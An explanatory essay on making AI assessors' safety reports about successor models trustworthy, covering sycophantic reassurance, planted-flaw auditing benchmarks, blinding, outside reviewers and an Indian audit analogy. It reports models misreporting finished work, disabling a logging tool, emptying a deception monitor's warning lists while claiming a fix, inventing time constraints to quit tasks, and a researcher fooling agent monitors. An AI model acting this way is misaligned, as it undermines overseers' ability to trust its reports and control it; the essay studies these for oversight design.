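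These cases are also limited evidence against the danger of sycophantic reassurance. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision-makers learned of the problem from tests and researchers. OpenAI's willingness to act would have made no difference if an assessor had described the model's misreporting as a matter of communication style and everyone had believed it.

### Safety staff, product staff and executives

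A developer is a group of people who want different things from a safety report. Safety staff have mostly asked for more time and closer monitoring. At OpenAI, they wrote the emails about testing and raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. At Anthropic, they would have liked longer to resolve open questions in the Opus 4.7 assessment, as Mythos Preview noted in its review. But safety staff also have deadlines, and after weeks of work on a report they may be glad to hear that nothing is missing from it.

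OpenAI's executives told worried employees to keep to the schedule, then gave up a planned launch a few months later. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Anthropic replied that it may hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An executive soon has to answer for a missed launch but may never have to answer for a rare accident, so the pressure for good news is probably strongest when a risk is serious but unlikely.

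These accounts barely mention product staff, so what they want is partly a guess. They usually have launch dates to meet and customers waiting. They also hear from customers when a model claims to have finished work that it hasn't, so they would have had their own reasons to want the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra fixed. They have less reason to care about a model that disables a logging tool in a few test sessions, because customers are unlikely to complain about it.

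An assessor may have to guess which of these people it is writing for. In the invented case of the logging tool, the predecessor had only one engineer's hopeful message to guess from.

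## Ways to make an AI assessor's report more trustworthy

In the invented case, the engineer told the predecessor what she hoped for. She could easily have left the release date and her opinion out of the request. Other remedies take more work. A developer can measure how often an assessor misses flaws, have people check its work against the evidence, or let someone else choose the assessor. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from coding projects, models with planted flaws and factory inspections in India.

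### Hiding the release date

A developer can give the assessor only the test results and a description of the tests, and withhold the release date, the staff's opinions and the result they expect. In the yes-man formula, this makes the boss's estimate harder to guess but doesn't reduce λ, the model's tendency to skew its report towards its guess of that estimate.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offers informal support for hiding deadlines. While trying to stop Claude models from quitting long tasks early, he began to suspect he should avoid any hint of hurry, because the models sometimes used it as an excuse to stop. They did the same with budgets, so he thinks it probably helps to set a budget higher than he would otherwise want. But the models also cited time constraints that did not exist, so an assessor may act as if a launch were near even when nobody has mentioned one.

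Blinding the assessor also removes useful information. A blinded reviewer could not have warned readers about the time pressure on the Opus 4.7 assessment, as Mythos Preview did. A developer could use two assessors, one to judge the blinded evidence and another to compare the draft report with the internal discussions. Someone with no stake in the launch should prepare the blinded evidence, because whoever removes the dates could also remove other information.

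### Asking for the case against release

The developer can also ask for the strongest case against release. A sycophantic assessor can then please its reader only by finding problems. Some of the optimists in Cotra's account hoped for roughly this.

However, a sycophantic model may produce a case whether or not a good one exists. Suppose an assessor with these instructions raises a serious objection to 95% of flawed successors and 80% of sound ones. If one successor in ten is flawed, an objection raises the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 12%. The absence of an objection is more informative, because it lowers the chance to just under 3%. The developer should treat the objections as leads and require each one to cite a transcript. The developer could also give the assessor the same instructions with the records of an older, well-understood model, to see how many objections the wording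 produces by itself.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attempt to force honesty backfired in a related setting. The researchers gave an investigator model a tool that altered the tested model's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. It identified the planted flaw in 22.3% of audits with the tool and 35.5% without it.

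There is little evidence on which prompts reduce sycophancy, and none of it comes from assessments of successor models. Sharma and colleagues made a reward model less sycophantic by adding a request for truthful answers. A direct question can also work where a general request fails. Greenblatt once asked a model to show him some data, and it gave him a badly flawed sample without comment, then pointed out the mistake as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

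An engineer could also ask directly whether the successor ever changed a setting that controls the record of its actions. Direct questions work only for flaws that somebody has already thought of, and they can narrow the search. When the investigator in *AuditBench* read summaries from an earlier automated audit, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Direct questions should therefore come after an open-ended review.

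### Deciding in advance what would stop a release

A developer can write its severity criteria before the results arrive. One rule might be that if the successor ever disables a record of its actions without telling the user, the release must wait until a person has explained why it did so. The release would then have to wait even if the predecessor described the logging incident in mild terms.

In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code mostly reversed its conclusions by leaving out such a rule, which would have been hard to do if someone else had written the rule. An assessor could still argue that the rule did not apply, perhaps by claiming that the successor had told the user when it mentioned "a configuration change".

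A tighter definition leaves less room for such arguments, but the assessor may then decline to answer, as Mythos Preview mostly did in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues. A developer should count a missing label as an open finding. The developer could also let staff tighten the criteria after seeing the results but require a written reason for loosening them, since nobody can foresee every kind of failure.

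### Scoring assessors on planted flaws

A developer can estimate how often an assessor misses flaws by testing it on planted ones. The results help readers judge how far to rely on the assessor's reports, though the testing doesn't make the assessor more honest.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested human auditors on a model they had given a hidden objective, which was to win reward in ways its developers did not intend, and had trained to conceal it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the training used fake documents describing made-up biases in reward models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise this experiment and describe a separate one in which talking to the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

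People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers also test automated auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's own audit. They trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless variants. One saboteur was supposed to repair a crashing program that monitored other models for deception. It emptied the program's lists of warning signs, then reported that the program was fixed. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and Bowman had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.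 He classified all five correctly.

The automated auditor alone would have exposed only one saboteur. For the other two, its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report did not. Their average scores also looked no worse than those of the harmless models. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The evidence had got lost among thousands of transcripts, many showing milder misconduct. A report can therefore omit the most important finding even if its author isn't trying to please anyone.

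*AuditBench* tests automated auditors on a larger scale. Its 56 models each have one of 14 planted behaviours and were further trained not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools and ended every audit with ten guesses at the behaviour. It found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool. The method of planting mattered just as much, with average success across tools ranging from 22.2% for the hardest group of models to 51.3% for the easiest.

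In one planted behaviour that closely resembles sycophantic reassurance, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this, and tools that read the model's internal activity did not help. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation was successful. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different companies. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits of one version and 15 of 16 of another, though both had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession.

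*AuditBench* counts an audit as successful if any of the auditor's ten guesses is right, so it does not measure false alarms. Readers of a safety report would need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose a developer gives an assessor 80 dossiers, half with a planted flaw, and it flags 30 of the flawed ones and 4 of the others. Its hit rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. If one real successor in ten is flawed, a clean report leaves a 3% chance of a flaw. But with only 40 dossiers of each kind, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%, and the false-alarm rate from 4% to 23%. The chance of a flaw after a clean report could then be from 1.6% to 5.5%. The developer should publish the counts as well as the percentages.

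Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. METR was not surprised that auditors had caught such broad, common and easily triggered behaviours, especially with access to the training data. It thought the results provided little evidence about rarer or more sophisticated misalignment. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. If the assessor in the example caught real flaws only half as often as planted ones, a clean report would leave a 7% chance of a flaw instead of 3%. A high score on planted flaws may therefore overstate an assessor's reliability, though a poor score is still a good reason to reject it.

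### Judges from other developers, open transcripts and saved drafts

A model from another developer has less reason to favour the successor and may not share all of its blind spots. Bowman and colleagues describe a precedent, a 2025 exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it covered models that were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release. For an unreleased successor, the developer would have to send confidential records to a rival's servers or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

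An outside model can be just as sycophantic. If it reads the engineer's hopeful message, it can infer which verdict she wants as easily as the predecessor can, so it needs the same blinding and test on planted flaws.

People provide a more independent check on a model than a second model does, at least on the questions Shi and colleagues studied. The errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a committee of people (1 would mean they always failed on the same questions). Someone who always knew which answer to believe would have scored 74.9% with the two models and 78% to 79% with one model and the people. Shi and colleagues also tried 260 automatic methods of choosing between a model's answer and the people's. On average, even the best method in each case was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than relying on whichever source was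 better. Developers should therefore investigate disagreements instead of settling them with a formula.

Human readers need the original transcripts, as Bowman did when he identified the saboteurs, and they need to choose sensibly which ones to read. In the earlier example, the successor disabled its logging tool in 6 of 400 runs. A reader who picks 20 runs at random has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one incident. If she picks them from the 80 runs in which the successor had permission to change the setting, the chance rises to 83%. The second sample takes no longer to read, but someone has to know which 80 runs to sample from.

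Saved drafts make it harder for a developer to repeat a review until it gets a clean report, and they let readers see where later drafts soften earlier ones. METR (2026) did something similar when it published its reviews of both the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It also published its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's section on automated research. In both cases, METR added an appendix explaining the differences.

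A developer could do the same with an AI assessor by automatically saving every prompt and answer, including those from rejected reviews. Staff might avoid the record by testing prompts informally first, so the system should log those attempts too. Someone outside the launch team would also have to read the log, or saving the rejected warnings would make no difference.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

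The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court-ordered scheme that began in 1996 required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits by auditors they chose and paid. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors apparently often skipped some measurements and made up the readings.

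In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

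Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut it most, presumably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

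The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, auditors known for leniency would get more work even with occasional checks.

| Change in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent for an AI assessor | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An outside body picks the model | The candidates may share blind spots |
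| Flat fee from a central pool | The outside body pays for the assessment | The model itself earns nothing |
| Unannounced repeat readings | People re-examine a random fifth of its judgements | No instrument can measure severity |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Training rewards findings that people later confirm | The developer usually controls the training |

Gujarat's auditors responded to the incentives they faced at the time, but a model's habits come from training that ended before the assessment began, so a new client won't reduce its λ. The new client may change which verdict the model thinks is welcome, but a sycophantic model could then exaggerate risks for an outside body that seems to want problems found. The closest equivalent to paying auditors for accuracy is to train the assessor on verified findings, and the outside body would need some say over that training.

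The cluster of readings just below the legal limit also suggests a risk in using fixed criteria. If a developer blocks releases when an incident rate exceeds 1%, a sycophantic assessor could report a rate just under 1%. Someone other than the assessor should calculate that rate from the logs.

### Outside reviewers

Human reviewers from outside the company have incentives more like those of Gujarat's auditors, because they may need the developer's goodwill to get access. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report shows how much an outsider can do with the developer's cooperation. Anthropic had concluded that its deployed models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe. From August 20, 2025, METR had access to the unredacted draft and could question staff.

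*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out on October 28 alongside reviews by METR and an internal team. Anthropic had at first said that training put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which mattered because such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions when it writes out its thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but thought that some of the reasoning might be overconfident.

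METR could not check everything Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its questions, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. Anthropic could also review the text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, though Anthropic made no changes. METR acknowledged that it had often assumed good faith and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game them.

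METR has since gained more independence. The companies that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the publication. But METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

An evaluator embedded in the company can look for problems that nobody thought to include in a report. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

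Working closely with a developer may make an evaluator less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A developer could limit this risk by rotating evaluators and letting them publish without its approval.

Outside reviewers would also find a safety case easier to check than an ordinary report. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For the invented successor, one claim might be that it does not hide its actions from users. The evidence would be the 400 runs, and in the argument the assessor would have to explain why 320 runs without the necessary permissions support the claim. The paper also proposes a registry that stores validated cases and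 lets oversight bodies trace changes.

A developer could make a safety case before training a model further as well as before releasing it. The structure of a safety case makes gaps easier to notice, but a sycophantic predecessor model could still choose the claims that are easiest to support. An outside reviewer should therefore be able to add claims that the developer must address.

Gujarat's experience shows that requiring audits by law isn't enough to make them reliable. Its plants risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. The regulator still expected the audits to be unreliable, so it treated its review of them mostly as a formality. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of public companies under an oversight body. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although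 three former heads of the financial regulator had supported such a rule. A law on AI audits would need to settle who chooses the auditor and what evidence the auditor can see.

### A protocol for one assessment

The following protocol combines these remedies for the case of the successor that disabled its logging tool. Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination. The test results arrive on Monday, and the developer hopes to release the model on Thursday. The hours are rough estimates of staff time.

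| When | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Two people write the criteria for blocking a release and send a copy to an outside reviewer | 8 |
| During training | Staff prepare 20 dossiers, half with planted flaws, and score the assessors on them | 24 |
| Monday | Someone outside the launch team saves the original transcripts and makes a copy without dates or staff opinions | 8 |
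| Tuesday | Two models from different developers review the copy, argue against release, then answer direct questions | 2 |
| Tuesday | Two people who haven't seen those reviews read 40 transcripts, half with the highest concern scores and half chosen at random from the 80 relevant runs | 10 |
| Wednesday | Staff apply the criteria, investigate disagreements and save every draft | 8 |
| Thursday to the next Wednesday | The outside reviewer examines the drafts and any transcripts she chooses, then publishes her findings | 40 |

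The total is 100 hours, close to the expert time Anthropic reported for the whole alignment assessment of Opus 4.8. The release moves back a week to the following Thursday, but the outside review could easily take longer than that, since METR's review of the sabotage report took almost ten weeks. Twenty practice dossiers are too few to estimate error rates precisely, though the developer could reuse them and add more for each new model.

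If the developer refused to move the date, the most useful steps would be to write the criteria before Monday, ask the predecessor directly about changes to logging, and have someone read 20 of the 80 relevant runs. Reading them would take five hours at 15 minutes each, and the reader would have an 83% chance of seeing the successor switch off its logging tool.
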